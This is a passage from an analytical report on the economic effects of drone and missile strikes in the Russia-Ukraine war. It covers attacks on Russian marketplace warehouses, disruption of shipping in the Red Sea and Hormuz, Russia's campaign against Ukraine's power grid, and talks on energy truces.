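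If all 19 were FP-1s, they cost about $1 million. The Moscow Times' *Can 'Russia's Amazon' Survive Ukraine's Drone Campaign?* gives figures that help estimate the loss from such a fire. Rebuilding costs about 70,000 roubles a square metre. After an ordinary fire in 2024 at a 112,000-square-metre warehouse in St Petersburg, sellers received almost 35 billion roubles for lost stock. A building of that size and its contents would therefore be worth about $530 million, and few other targets are worth so much relative to the cost of attacking them.

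### How much storage Wildberries lost

As with the refineries, some estimates count every site that drones hit and others only the space that stopped working. After the first week, Kommersant's *Ягодный взрыв* (2026) estimated that the five sites hit so far held 14.3 per cent of Wildberries' space, but that only 8 per cent would suspend work. OSW put the space destroyed by 5 August at about 25 per cent. The exiled outlet Vyorstka, cited by The Moscow Times, estimated that 14 warehouses and 27 per cent of the space were out of operation. Yet *The consumer boom is over* (Belkin, 2026) gives only 20 per cent for the end of August, after several more weeks of strikes.

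Some damaged sites had probably reopened by then. Drones hit Ozon's Orenburg warehouse on the night of 27 August, for example, and it was working again by the time the company announced the attack, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones attack Ozon warehouses in two Russian cities* (2026). A fifth to a quarter is a reasonable estimate of Wildberries' loss at its worst. Losing that share was especially serious because Ukraine concentrated on the big regional hubs. By late August it had disabled eight of the company's ten largest warehouses, according to NV's *Wildberries sellers in Russia complain of unpaid compensation for destroyed goods* (2026).

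### Sellers and their insurers

Small firms bore much of the loss. Forbes Russia estimated that the fires might have destroyed sellers' goods worth 215 to 280 billion roubles (up to about $3.4 billion), and OSW thinks tens of thousands of businesses may have suffered. Wildberries' chief executive, Tatyana Kim, said the company had no legal duty to compensate them but was discussing help. In late November sellers were still complaining that they had not been paid. In July one had received about 20 per cent of the value of its burned goods, but it had received nothing since. The owner of the clothing brand Finn Flare, which had lost more than 200 million roubles' worth of stock, said she had received nothing.

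Insurance covered less than it seemed to. Wildberries had insured all its warehouses, but standard policies for large industrial sites exclude terrorism, according to Prime's *Все складские комплексы Wildberries застрахованы* (2026). Vedomosti's *Wildberries включила атаки беспилотников в страхование заказов* (2026) reports that in August the company extended its insurance of customers' orders to cover drone attacks, but that this did not include goods still in its warehouses.

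Insurers then quickly raised their prices. At one company, the rate for a modern dry warehouse rose from 0.08–0.15 per cent of the sum insured in June to 3–5 per cent in September, according to The Moscow Times' *Страхование складских помещений подорожало в десятки раз* (2026). Owners of large warehouses had to bear the first 250 to 500 million roubles of any loss, up from 30 to 40 million in July. In a report carried by the state broadcaster Vesti, a broker said that some insurers had stopped offering drone cover and others were quoting rates of up to 60 per cent to deter customers.

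These prices are painful, but warehouses can still operate. A broker put the annual premium for a warehouse with 10 billion roubles of stock at up to 500 million roubles, compared with 20 to 25 million a year earlier. If the stock turns over ten times a year, the extra cost is up to about 0.5 per cent of sales. A seller can pass that on to customers, or go without insurance and accept the risk.

### Rerouting around the damage

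Sellers adapted within weeks. By the end of August, 97.4 per cent of those on Wildberries were storing at least some goods themselves, nearly double the earlier share, according to Meduza's *Russian marketplace sellers started storing goods in own warehouses after drone strikes* (2026). At Ozon the share rose by 7.8 percentage points to 73.1 per cent. The marketplaces charge these sellers higher commissions, and their goods can take longer to arrive. But thousands of small storerooms are much harder to burn down than a dozen giant warehouses. A deputy trade minister said in September that Russia need not rebuild every damaged warehouse.

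Customers adapted too. Wildberries' share of large sellers' combined sales on Wildberries and Ozon fell from 57.5 per cent in January to 41.2 per cent in August, according to The Moscow Times' *Wildberries после ударов по складам перестал быть крупнейшим маркетплейсом России* (2026). The strikes can explain the whole fall only if all of it came after mid-July, and Wildberries says the sample of 2,970 sellers doesn't reflect the full market. Experts quoted in Meduza's *Major sellers increased sales on Ozon after Ukrainian drone strikes hit Wildberries* (2026) still blame the strikes, which damaged Wildberries more than Ozon.

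Ozon's results for July to September are the best evidence that Russians kept shopping. Meduza's *Russian online marketplace Ozon lost billions of rubles to Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026) reports that attacks on 11 of its centres cost it 30.1 billion roubles, yet its profit rose by 25 per cent to 3.7 billion and it delivered 76 per cent more orders than a year earlier. The loss was about 2 per cent of the 1.6 trillion roubles that customers spent through the site. These results somewhat overstate how well Ozon withstood the strikes, because Ukraine attacked its warehouses only in the last 40 days of the quarter and some of its new customers came from Wildberries. Ozon also earned far less than it would have without the strikes, since the damage was eight times its profit.

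Ukraine has kept up the attacks, hitting an Ozon centre in Adygeysk with drones in early November, according to NV's *Drones hit Russian e-commerce giant Ozon's fulfillment hub in Adygeysk* (2026). In October it also began striking data centres belonging to Russia's largest bank, the tax service and the technology company Yandex, causing widespread disruption to other companies' online services. Data centres may prove a more damaging target than warehouses, because many firms depend on the same one and cannot move their computing to an empty building as they could move goods.

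### Does the damage spread?

OSW argues that the warehouse strikes spread the economic damage of the war beyond fuel. Wildberries handles up to 45 per cent of Russian online trade, so its troubles affect small firms, consumers and the banks that lend to it. The strikes also made the war harder to ignore before September's parliamentary election. Belkin writes that the online marketplaces had let their customers live almost as if there were no war for four years.

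The economist Dmitry Nekrasov thinks the economic danger is small. He assumed total losses of 200 billion roubles, slightly less than 0.1 per cent of Russia's GDP. A refinery fire can leave farms, airlines and hauliers short of fuel, but a customer who can't buy a kettle from Wildberries can buy one from Ozon or a shop.

His figure is probably too low. Data Insight, a market research firm, put Wildberries' own losses at 147 to 280 billion roubles and Ozon's at about 100 billion, three times what Ozon later reported. Adding Forbes Russia's estimate for sellers' goods gives a total of 460 to 660 billion. Even this is only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of GDP. Novaya Gazeta Europe's figure for online trade, 5 to 6 per cent of GDP, appears to be total sales divided by GDP, which makes the trade look more vital to the economy than it is. Much of the price of a kettle, for example, goes to the factory that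 made it, often in China, and Russia does not lose that production when a warehouse burns.

So Nekrasov is right about the size of the damage, and buyers and sellers quickly moved elsewhere, which supports his view that it doesn't spread through the economy. If it does spread, it will most likely be through debt. Wildberries is thought to owe about 1.3 trillion roubles, some of it to the state-controlled bank VTB, and a collapse would hurt its lenders. The state could probably prevent that, since The Moscow Times calculates that paying sellers 250 billion roubles would raise the planned budget deficit only from 1.6 to 1.7 per cent of GDP.

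The campaign may also have weakened Ukraine's attacks on refineries. It began during a lull in those attacks, and between 16 and 22 July Russian refining rose by 400,000 barrels a day. Ukraine was soon attacking both kinds of target, but each drone can hit only one. On the other hand, Russia now has dozens more large buildings to defend, and any air defences it moves to them must come from somewhere else.

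### Russian strikes on Ukrainian warehouses

Russia began attacking warehouses earlier, often with missiles. In October 2023 a missile strike on a sorting terminal near Kharkiv killed at least six employees of Nova Poshta, Ukraine's largest private parcel company. The company kept operating and could send parcels through its other terminals. Late in 2025 Russia destroyed large warehouses belonging to the country's two dominant medicine distributors, Optima Pharm in Kyiv and BaDM in Dnipro, and each lost stock worth roughly $100 million. Losing medicines is more worrying than losing clothes or appliances, and supply is unusually concentrated, with two firms serving most of the country's pharmacies. Even so, Ukraine avoided a lasting national shortage. The distributors had other warehouses, pharmacies had stocks, and suppliers could send more from abroad.

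Neither side's warehouse strikes have won a political concession. Much like the bombing of Schweinfurt, they burned buildings and stock but left the other side able to find another route.

### Why a few hits can stop many ships

At sea, much of the damage to trade comes from the threat of attack alone. A ship sails only if its owner will risk it, its crew will board it and an insurer will cover it. If each agreed 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about a third of ships would sail. In practice their decisions are linked, because owners and crews see a rise in insurance prices as a sign of danger.

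Ordinary marine insurance excludes war. Owners buy war cover separately and pay an extra premium when a ship enters an area that insurers list as dangerous. This premium usually covers seven days at a time, so insurers can change the price within days of an attack. Seafarers' contracts often let them refuse to enter such areas, and banks that have lent money on a ship can object to an uninsured voyage.

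For a ship worth $100 million, an insurance premium of 0.05 per cent costs $50,000 and one of 0.7 per cent costs $700,000. If a longer, safer route would add $600,000 in fuel and time, the owner saves money by taking it once the premium passes 0.6 per cent. An attacker can therefore divert the ship without firing at it. A warehouse owner facing a similar rise in premiums can't move the building, so it usually stays in use.

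### The Red Sea

The Houthis began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, demanding that Israel end its war in Gaza, and attacked more than 100 over the next year or so. The Suez Canal, at the northern end of the Red Sea, handled about 26,400 ships in 2023 and 13,200 in 2024. Insurance premiums rose from less than 0.1 per cent of a ship's value to between 0.7 and 1 per cent at the worst times. Most large container lines went round Africa instead, which typically added ten days or more to the voyage, and many were still doing so two years later. American and European warships shot down many of the missiles and drones, but not enough to bring the container lines back.

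The risk to any one ship was low. A hundred attacks in a year with 13,200 transits would be about one attack for every 130 transits, and many of the weapons missed. This rate makes the route look safer than it was, because the ships in most danger had already gone elsewhere, but it shows how little force the Houthis needed to divert shipping once a detour was available.

Aerial drones were cheap and kept up a constant threat, but other weapons did the worst damage. The Houthis sank four ships. The first sank after a missile hit it, and the second after an explosive boat hit it. They sank the other two in July 2025 using boats, rocket-propelled grenades and, in at least one case, missiles. They also captured a ship by helicopter. The campaign would have been weaker without aerial drones, but those drones alone might well have reduced traffic less.

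The Houthis gained little politically. Israel's port at Eilat lost nearly all its business, but most Israeli trade goes through the Mediterranean. Egypt, which wasn't a party to the war, lost about 60 per cent of its Suez Canal revenue in 2024. Israel kept fighting in Gaza, and there is no good evidence that the shipping attacks brought about the 2025 ceasefires. The United States did stop bombing Yemen in May 2025 in return for a Houthi promise to leave American ships alone, but this only ended an air campaign that the shipping attacks had provoked.

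### The Strait of Hormuz

Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, around a fifth of the world's consumption. Pipelines in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bypass the strait but could carry only part of that amount, and most Gulf ports have no other way out to sea. When Iran closed the strait in March 2026, tanker traffic fell to a small fraction of its earlier level within days.

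War-risk premiums rose several-fold, to 1 per cent of a ship's value or more. Owners could still buy cover at these higher rates, but most kept their ships away, partly because few wanted to send crews past a hostile coast. Government-backed insurance may therefore not be enough to reopen a strait, since it can pay for a lost ship but does not make the passage safer.

No one can say how much of the closure was due to drones. Iran also had missiles, mines and fast boats, and the strait is so narrow that ships pass within easy reach of all of them. Mines may deter shipowners even if nobody has found any. Drones gave Iran another weapon, which it could launch from almost anywhere along its coast and replace cheaply after American air strikes.

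Iran gained more from the closure than anyone gained from the other attacks on trade described here. The closure raised fuel prices for American voters, which hurt the government that could grant what Iran wanted. But the relief that Iran won in the June memorandum soon lapsed, and the United States could respond without drones by using its warships to stop Iran's own exports while the closure lasted.

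### Tankers and the Sea of Azov

Ukraine has tried to put similar pressure on ships carrying Russian oil. In late November 2025, its sea drones (small unmanned boats packed with explosives) hit two empty shadow-fleet tankers off the Turkish coast. In December, it used aerial drones against another tanker in the Mediterranean. Insurers raised their prices for ships calling at Russia's Black Sea ports.

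These attacks didn't stop the trade, and Russia's seaborne crude exports kept rising in 2026. Shadow-fleet owners already use ageing ships with doubtful insurance, so higher premiums in London affect them less than they would a large container line. The owners also earned well for the risk because oil prices were high. Moscow made no concession, and Vladimir Putin responded to the first attacks by threatening to cut Ukraine off from the sea.

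Ukraine has also struck shipping in the Sea of Azov, where Russia now holds the entire coast. Ships and sea drones can reach it from the Black Sea only through the guarded Kerch Strait, so aerial drones probably matter more there than in the Red Sea or the Gulf. The ports are too shallow for large tankers and mostly serve small ships carrying grain and other bulk goods. Russia can send much of that cargo overland to deeper ports such as Novorossiysk, though this costs more. Strikes in the Sea of Azov could hurt exporters and complicate supplies to occupied territory while leaving most of Russia's foreign trade unaffected.

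### The geography that coercion through trade needs

Sea trade is easier to interrupt than industry. A Greek shipowner or a Filipino sailor has no stake in the war and can go elsewhere, while a refinery manager is under government pressure to make repairs. Ships are therefore a good target for cheap weapons, even if few get through. Trade also recovers more easily than industry if the danger recedes. After Russia withdrew from a deal on grain exports in July 2023, Ukraine opened its own route along the western coast of the Black Sea, where its missiles and sea drones had largely driven out the Russian fleet. That November it arranged cheaper war insurance with London underwriters, and by early 2024 its ports were shipping nearly as much as before the invasion.

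An attacker gains political leverage from interrupting trade only if it can reach a passage that the target, or someone with influence over the target, cannot do without. The Strait of Hormuz meets that condition because it is narrow, Iran holds one shore, and most of the Gulf's oil has no other way out. The Red Sea meets it only partly, because ships can go around Africa and Israel also has ports on the Mediterranean.

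Ukraine would struggle to coerce Russia by stopping its trade. Russia exports from the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Arctic and the Pacific, and by pipeline to China, and Ukraine borders none of the straits that lead from the Baltic or the Black Sea to the open ocean. Ukraine would have to keep several distant ports shut at once, which is more like bombing an industry than closing a strait. Ukraine's sea trade is more exposed, because most of it leaves from a cluster of ports around Odesa and on the Danube that Russian drones can reach every night. But Ukraine has land borders with the European Union, so even if its coast were closed, it could still trade by land, though more slowly and expensively.

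## What have Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid achieved?

Russia has damaged Ukraine's power system so badly that in January 2026 Ukraine could generate only 11 of the 18 gigawatts it needed. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) The grid kept working because crews repaired it, neighbouring countries sold Ukraine electricity and the grid operator rationed the supply. By late November 2026, before the coldest weeks of the fifth winter of strikes, some regions were going without power for up to 16 hours a day. Russia's campaign is the longest test so far of economic coercion with cheap drones, though ballistic missiles did part of the damage.

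### From hundreds of drones to thousands

Russia launched about 250 Shaheds in October 2022 and about 5,500 in October 2025. CSIS counts around 55,000 drones and just under 2,000 missiles in all of 2025. Russia's largest overnight attack of 2024 used 193 drones. It sent nearly 500 on 13 December 2025, and its largest attack of November 2026 used 707, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026).

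The number of drones Russia launches each month has grown much more slowly since the autumn of 2025. Russia launched almost 6,900 in September 2025, according to the IEA's *Ukraine’s Energy Security* (2025). Owl Insight counts 6,421 in the night attacks of November 2026. h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) cites Ukrainian military figures of more than 1,900 for the last full week of that month, a pace of about 8,200 a month. Even that higher figure is only about a fifth above the September 2025 total.

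The drones themselves changed more. About 44 per cent of those in Owl Insight's count, or roughly 2,800, had jet engines. That is far fewer than the 6,500 jet-powered drones that Ukraine's prime minister had said Russia might launch that month (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*).

### Counting damage by region

CSIS also studied where Russian missiles and drones did damage, using Ukrainian air force reports that it checked against open sources. It found 358 damage reports in 2023, 650 in 2024 and 1,553 in 2025. To compare regions, it counted "damage-days", the days in a month on which a region had at least one report of damage.

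In 2023 the typical region suffered damage on two or three days a month, wherever it was. By 2025 the median was 12 days a month in regions near the front, seven on the southern coast and still three in the rear. Damage was nearly 20 per cent more frequent in winter than in other months. Russia launched about 24 per cent more Shaheds in winter but only 8 per cent more ballistic missiles.

These figures show that Russia was hitting more places more often, but they are a poor measure of lost electricity. A day when one drone breaks some windows counts the same as a day when missiles wreck a power station. In a region that Russia already hits almost every day, the number of damage-days can barely rise, even if the attacks get much worse. The data also cover houses, ports and railways as well as the grid. CSIS found more damage in regions with more industry, but those regions also have more people,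 so it could not tell whether industry or population attracts the strikes.

Counts of attacks on energy sites are narrower but hard to compare. Semafor cites data from ACLED, a conflict database, showing at least 1,894 attacks between February 2022 and February 2026, or about nine a week. Ukraine's energy ministry counted 128 in the week of 2–8 November 2026, according to *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* (Cook, 2026). The attacks have certainly become more frequent, but probably not 14 times as frequent, because the ministry is likely to record many small strikes that ACLED leaves out.

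### Substations, power stations and the Dnipro

Russia began by attacking the network that carries electricity. Wang's (2026) survey of the campaign, *战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训*, describes how the first strikes in autumn 2022 hit high-voltage substations, where transformers change the voltage so that power can travel long distances and then enter local networks. Substations are large and hard to protect, and manufacturers build big transformers to order, so replacing one can take a long time. When those attacks were at their worst, Kyiv had no power for four to eight hours a day. In spring 2024 Russia turned to power stations and knocked out more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity.

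In 2025 Russia apparently tried to overload Ukraine's whole grid by attacking it east of the Dnipro. This could work because Ukraine's three remaining nuclear plants are in the west and centre, while many of the regions short of power are in the east. When a line or substation fails, its load moves to other lines and substations. If they can't carry it, they shut down too, unless the operator quickly cuts off customers.

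An attacker can worsen a power shortage without hitting a power station by reducing how much electricity can move between regions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the west generates 8 gigawatts and needs 6, while the east generates 3 and needs 6. If the lines between them can carry 2 gigawatts, the east gets the whole western surplus and is still 1 gigawatt short. If strikes cut the lines' capacity to half a gigawatt, the east is 2.5 gigawatts short while 1.5 gigawatts go unused in the west.

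Russia has partly achieved this. In October 2025 the IEA warned that attacks were increasingly separating the well-supplied west from the east, so imported power might not reach the people who needed it most. A year later Ukrenergo, the state high-voltage grid operator, described shortages as local but spreading, according to LB.ua's *Перші морози та посилені російські атаки* (2026). In early December 2026 damaged equipment limited supply around Kyiv and Dnipro, and low voltage forced emergency cuts in the Kharkiv region. But the grid had not split in two, and the cascade that Russian planners apparently hoped for had not spread across the whole country.

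Russia used a similar method against Odesa's ports, whose cranes and grain conveyors need electricity, so an attacker that cuts the power can slow several terminals without hitting each one. An attack on 13 December 2025, during a winter when Russia was concentrating on Odesa's grid, left more than a million Ukrainians without power. CSIS finds that severe damage to the local grid makes the ports much harder to run, but it gives no figure for lost cargo. Ports can run essential equipment on generators, so the strikes have probably caused delays and extra costs more than long closures.

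### Supply and demand by winter

Before 2022 Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of capacity that operators could turn on demand, by the IEA's count. *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* (Aris, 2026) gives a figure of "just under 60GW", which probably also includes wind, solar and plants that were not available. Ukraine lost 19 gigawatts in the first year of the war, but Russian troops captured some of that, including the 6-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The strikes of spring 2024 reduced this capacity to 12 gigawatts.

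The table compares supply with the highest demand in each period. The figures for summer 2024 come from Offshore Technology's *IEA report points to large shortfall in Ukraine's power supply this winter*, and the supply figure for the following winter comes from DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank. The figures for early 2026 come from the Razumkov Centre's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in February 2026* (2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

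| Period | Supply, gigawatts | Peak demand, gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first year of war | About 19 (capacity) | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | – | 18 |
| Summer 2024 | Less than 10 | 12 |
| Winter 2024–25 | More than 15 | 16.5 |
| October 2025 | 17.6 (ministry forecast) | – |
| January 2026 | 11, before imports | 18 |
| February 2026 | 12.3, with imports | 16.4 |
| August 2026 | 12 (capacity) | – |

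Ukraine mostly avoided regular scheduled power cuts in the winter of 2024–25, although the IEA had warned of a shortfall of up to 6 gigawatts, a third of expected demand. Ukraine had repaired about 3 gigawatts of capacity, and the weather was mild. An observer that spring might reasonably have thought that Ukraine was repairing its grid faster than Russia was damaging it.

From spring 2024 to October 2025, Ukraine raised its capacity from 12 gigawatts to an expected 17.6, or by about a third of a gigawatt a month. By January 2026 it had only 11, a loss of more than 2 gigawatts a month. The figures don't all measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that Russia can destroy capacity several times faster than Ukraine can rebuild it.

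Ukraine also seems to have recovered much less in the summer of 2026 than in the summer of 2025. In August the energy minister said capacity was still 12 gigawatts. In September Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of Ukrenergo, said Ukraine could generate only 60 per cent of the electricity it needed (Бондаренко, 2026, *Произвести можно 60 % от потребности*). On 9 November households in about half of Ukraine's regions had no power. Later that month Ukraine stopped exporting electricity and came to rely more on imports (Shakhova, 2026, *Ukraine stops electricity exports as Russian attacks strain power grid*). In September 2025 it had exported more than in any previous month since the invasion. By 4 December Ukrenergo had extended scheduled outages to most of the country.

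### What kept the system running

In the first winter, repair crews used mobile transformers and temporary patches to get round wrecked substations. In November 2026 they restored power to almost 15 million customers, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026), though that total probably counts many customers more than once. Vivdych's *Fix it, get hit again* (2026) reports the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, as saying that Russia has responded by attacking the same places again while crews are working there. An attack in Kyiv on 2 December killed three energy workers. Air raid alerts also interrupt repairs, and each repeat strike on a substation uses up more spare parts.

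Ukraine can import electricity only because it connected its grid to Europe's in March 2022, a few weeks after the invasion. In October 2025 the IEA put the firm winter limit on imports at 2.1 gigawatts, less than a third of the 7-gigawatt gap in January 2026. A decision in Brussels alone can't raise the limit, because lines on both sides of the border are congested.

Most of Ukraine's remaining electricity comes from nuclear plants, which can produce about 7.7 gigawatts. If they were running at full power in January, they supplied about 70 per cent of what Ukraine could generate. The Razumkov Centre estimates that Russia has destroyed up to 90 per cent of thermal capacity and over 40 per cent of hydropower. Thermal and hydropower plants used to adjust their output as demand changed through the day, which reactors do badly, so their loss also makes it harder to match supply to demand.

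Small generators, batteries and solar panels do more to protect people from blackouts than to close the national gap in electricity supply. Semafor's correspondent in Kyiv wrote in February 2026 that most households and small businesses had their own generators or batteries, and that solar panels were everywhere. But solar panels produce little in a Ukrainian winter. In September 2025 the energy company DTEK opened a network of large batteries that can supply 0.2 gigawatts for two hours. This is about 3 per cent of the January gap, but batteries are also very useful for steadying the grid in the seconds after a power station fails.

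The government has also been preparing regional networks to run as "islands" if they are cut off from the rest of the grid. Riabtsev (2026), in *Ukraine's Energy Sector in April 2026*, puts funding for energy projects in 21 regions since June 2024 at 41.5 billion hryvnias. Helme (2026), in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system*, reports that the plans for the coming winter were only 47 per cent complete at the start of September 2026.

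Air defence reduces how much crews have to repair. At the pace of late November 2026, Russia would launch about 8,200 drones a month. About 1,400 would get past if Ukraine stopped 83 per cent of them, and about 820 if it stopped 90 per cent. So a fairly small improvement in interception would spare the grid hundreds of drones a month.

When all of this isn't enough, Ukrenergo cuts people's power on a schedule. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, so these outages keep the grid from collapsing, though people often take them as a sign that it is failing.

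### Drones and ballistic missiles

Russia fired over 700 per cent more ballistic missiles in 2025 than in 2023, according to CSIS. In 2026 it had fired 167 by July. Ukraine was stopping only about a tenth of them, so about 150 would have got through. If each of those carried 500 kilograms of explosive, they delivered about 75 tonnes in total.

Russia launched roughly 30,000 drones over the same six months. If between 10 and 17 per cent arrived, each carrying 50 kilograms of explosive, they delivered between 150 and 255 tonnes. The real figure is lower because many were decoys without explosives. Neither this total nor the one for ballistic missiles includes cruise missiles. Drones probably delivered more explosive than ballistic missiles and hit far more places. But on average, each ballistic missile launched delivered as much explosive as 50 to 90 drones.

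Heavy warheads are better than drones at breaking concrete and wrecking the turbines inside a power station, while drones are well suited to hitting transformers, which are full of oil and often stand in the open. Yet in September 2025, 19 drones severely damaged the Trypilska power station near Kyiv, which Ukraine had recently rebuilt after Russia destroyed it the year before. At the arrival rate of that December, Russia would have to launch about 110 Shaheds for 19 to arrive. At $50,000 apiece, they would cost $5.6 million, far less than a power station.

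In the week of 22–28 November 2026, Russia fired only eight missiles at Ukraine, yet power shortages kept spreading. This suggests that drones can keep a damaged grid from recovering with little help from missiles. It doesn't show that drones could have done all the damage themselves, since Russia had fired 84 missiles in one night earlier that month, by Owl Insight's count. Cold weather was also raising demand.

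### How badly the grid is damaged

Ukraine has lost about two-thirds of the generating capacity it had before 2022, some of it to occupation, and has no spare plants left to make up for new losses. Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lessons from last winter* that the system avoided collapse in 2025–26 but remained highly vulnerable. Wang cites an international estimate of nearly $91 billion for restoring and rebuilding Ukraine's energy sector over ten years. Russia's 55,000 drones of 2025 would have cost $2.75 billion at $50,000 each. This comparison leaves out the cost of missiles, and some of the damage came from artillery and ground fighting, but Russia has clearly spent much less on the strikes than Ukraine will have to spend on rebuilding.

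The most dangerous further loss would be nuclear output. Russia could cause it without hitting a reactor, because a nuclear plant that can't send out its electricity has to reduce power or shut down. Damaging the substations around one plant could deprive Ukraine of more electricity than destroying several small thermal stations.

Russia has done less damage to Ukraine's grid in more than four years than the American-led coalition did to Iraq's in six weeks. This is partly because Russia does not control the air and partly because Ukraine could repair the damage and buy power abroad.

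The strikes have done less to deny Ukraine the means to fight. Ukraine greatly expanded its production of interceptors and long-range drones during the blackouts, though industry faces limits on the power it can use and the country would surely make more weapons with a working grid. Arms makers probably get power before other customers or generate their own, as German factories got nitrogen before farms did. Households and ordinary businesses have borne most of the shortage.

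## Has economic damage produced concessions?

By early December 2026 neither side's economic strikes had won a concession on the main issues of the war. Russia was still demanding land its army had not captured, even though its refineries were processing about half as much crude as two years earlier. Ukraine has moved further from its original demands than Russia has, but the timing suggests this was due more to setbacks at the front and pressure from Washington than to blackouts. The strikes have led both governments to discuss a narrower deal, in which each would stop hitting the other's energy sites, but no such truce has lasted.

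### What each side demanded, and what it demands now

| Issue | Russia, 2022 | Russia, December 2026 | Ukraine, 2022 | Ukraine, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Crimea and the Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk) in February; Kherson and Zaporizhzhia too from September | At least the rest of the Donbas; still claims all four regions | Return of all occupied land | Ceasefire on the current front line, without legal recognition of Russian rule |
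| NATO | Ukraine must stay out | Ukraine must stay out | Offered neutrality in March, applied to join in September | Has offered to drop its bid for binding security guarantees |
| Ceasefire | Only once Ukraine accepts terms | Only once Ukraine accepts terms | Only with a Russian withdrawal | At once, before peace talks |

Russia's position has hardly changed. In June 2024 President Vladimir Putin demanded that Ukraine withdraw from all four regions and give up joining NATO. Two years later the Kremlin said those conditions still stood, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says Russia’s stance on conditions for a Ukraine peace deal* (2026). OSW (2025) found that the terms Russia presented in June 2025 largely repeated those of spring 2022 but added demands, such as Ukrainian elections.

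One possible sign of movement is that most accounts of Russia's terms since Putin met President Donald Trump in Anchorage, Alaska, in August 2025 have concentrated on the part of the Donbas that Ukraine still holds, a smaller demand than four whole regions. On 19 November 2026 Putin told Kyiv to accept compromises that the Americans had proposed before Anchorage. According to RBC-Ukraine, he asked whether it made sense to hold the last 10 per cent of the Donetsk region, whatever the consequences, if Ukraine would lose it anyway.

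If Russia did reduce its demand, refinery strikes were probably not the reason. Ukraine's first seriously damaging wave of refinery attacks had barely begun when the Anchorage meeting took place, and Russia has not lowered its demands since, although its refining has fallen much further. Russia may not have reduced its demands at all. NV's *Putin confirms peace talks are only possible if Ukraine capitulates* (2026) reports that Putin named three bases for talks: the Istanbul agreements of 2022, his June 2024 speech and Anchorage. The territorial demands differ among the three, so he can return to the larger one at any time. According to Aris's *Russia rejects an air truce* (2026), Ukrainian member of parliament Anna Skorokhod said in September 2026 that Russia had added demands that Ukraine recognise Russian territorial claims and amend its constitution.

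Ukraine has shifted its position much more. In November 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky's "peace formula" required Russian troops to leave the whole country. In June 2026, he told an interviewer that freezing the front line was "the quickest way" to stop the war, though he denied that this meant giving in to Russia (Kyiv Post). On 29 November, he repeated that Ukraine was ready to stop on the current line, which he called a big compromise (VolynPost). Chatham House (2026) judged that Ukraine could accept a frozen line if it could still defend the rest of its territory and move towards joining the European Union.

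Most of this change came before the worst blackouts. In late 2024 Zelensky began to say that Ukraine might accept a ceasefire and recover the occupied land later by diplomacy. In March 2025 he accepted an American proposal for a general 30-day ceasefire, about a week after Washington suspended military aid and intelligence sharing. Ukraine had mostly avoided scheduled power cuts that winter, but its 2023 counteroffensive had failed and Russia had been advancing for more than a year.

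The next winter was far worse for the grid, and it brought one concession. In December 2025 Zelensky offered to drop Ukraine's NATO bid in exchange for guarantees. But he explained that the United States and some European countries did not support membership, so Ukraine was giving up something it had little chance of getting. He held firm on territory, rejecting an American idea for Ukrainian troops to leave Donetsk and the area to become a demilitarised economic zone (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Russian missile attacks may have been putting more pressure on him to find a way out of the war, as Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS argued in August 2026, but in November he was offering the same terms he had offered for well over a year.

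### The energy truces

Each side would give up much less in an energy truce than in a peace settlement, so if economic damage has any bargaining value, it should appear first in negotiations over an energy truce. The table lists the main truce proposals since 2025, with the latest estimate of how much crude Russia was refining at the time. A dash means there is no comparable estimate.

| Date | Proposal | Proposed by | Russian refining, million barrels a day | What Russia did |
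|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | No energy strikes for 30 days | United States | – | Agreed; both sides alleged violations |
| December 2025 | Mutual halt to energy strikes | Ukraine | 5.3 | Refused |
| January 2026 | A one-week pause | United States | – | Paused for a few days, on disputed terms |
| June 2026 | Mutual halt to long-range strikes | Ukraine, according to Putin | 3.8 | Refused |
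| September 2026 | No air strikes, or none on energy | United States and Ukraine | About 3.8 | Refused |
| October 2026 | An "energy ceasefire" | Trump | 4.3 | Did not confirm it |

The March 2025 pause in energy strikes let Russia avoid a general ceasefire. Ukraine had accepted the American plan for one, but in a phone call with Trump, Putin agreed only to stop attacking energy infrastructure. The Atlantic Council's *Trump’s energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin’s war machine* described this as a calculated concession that gave Trump a result and let Putin prolong the negotiations. The timing also suited Russia, because the heating season was ending, so attacks on the grid were about to do less harm, while Ukraine was getting better at reaching refineries. The two governments accused each other of violations almost from the start, and the Kremlin let the pause expire in April.

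This is still the best evidence that the refinery strikes had some bargaining value, because Russia could have refused any pause at all. But they gained Ukraine only a month of partial relief, at a time of year when it needed relief least.

On 9 December 2025 Zelensky said Ukraine was ready for an energy truce and implied that it would spare Russian sites if Russia spared Ukrainian ones. Odessa Journal's *ISW* reports that this time the Kremlin refused. Russia's refineries had largely recovered from the autumn strikes, and the coldest months were still to come.

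American officials tried again at talks in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. On 29 January Trump announced that he had asked Putin not to fire on Kyiv and other cities for a week, and that Putin had agreed. FDD's *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks, Ending Brief Energy Truce* (2026) reports that the two sides disagreed about the terms. Zelensky said the pause had started the night after the announcement, while the Kremlin said Putin had promised only to spare Kyiv until 1 February. On 2 February Russia launched 450 drones and 71 missiles, including a record number of ballistic ones. The attack left more than 1,100 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heat.

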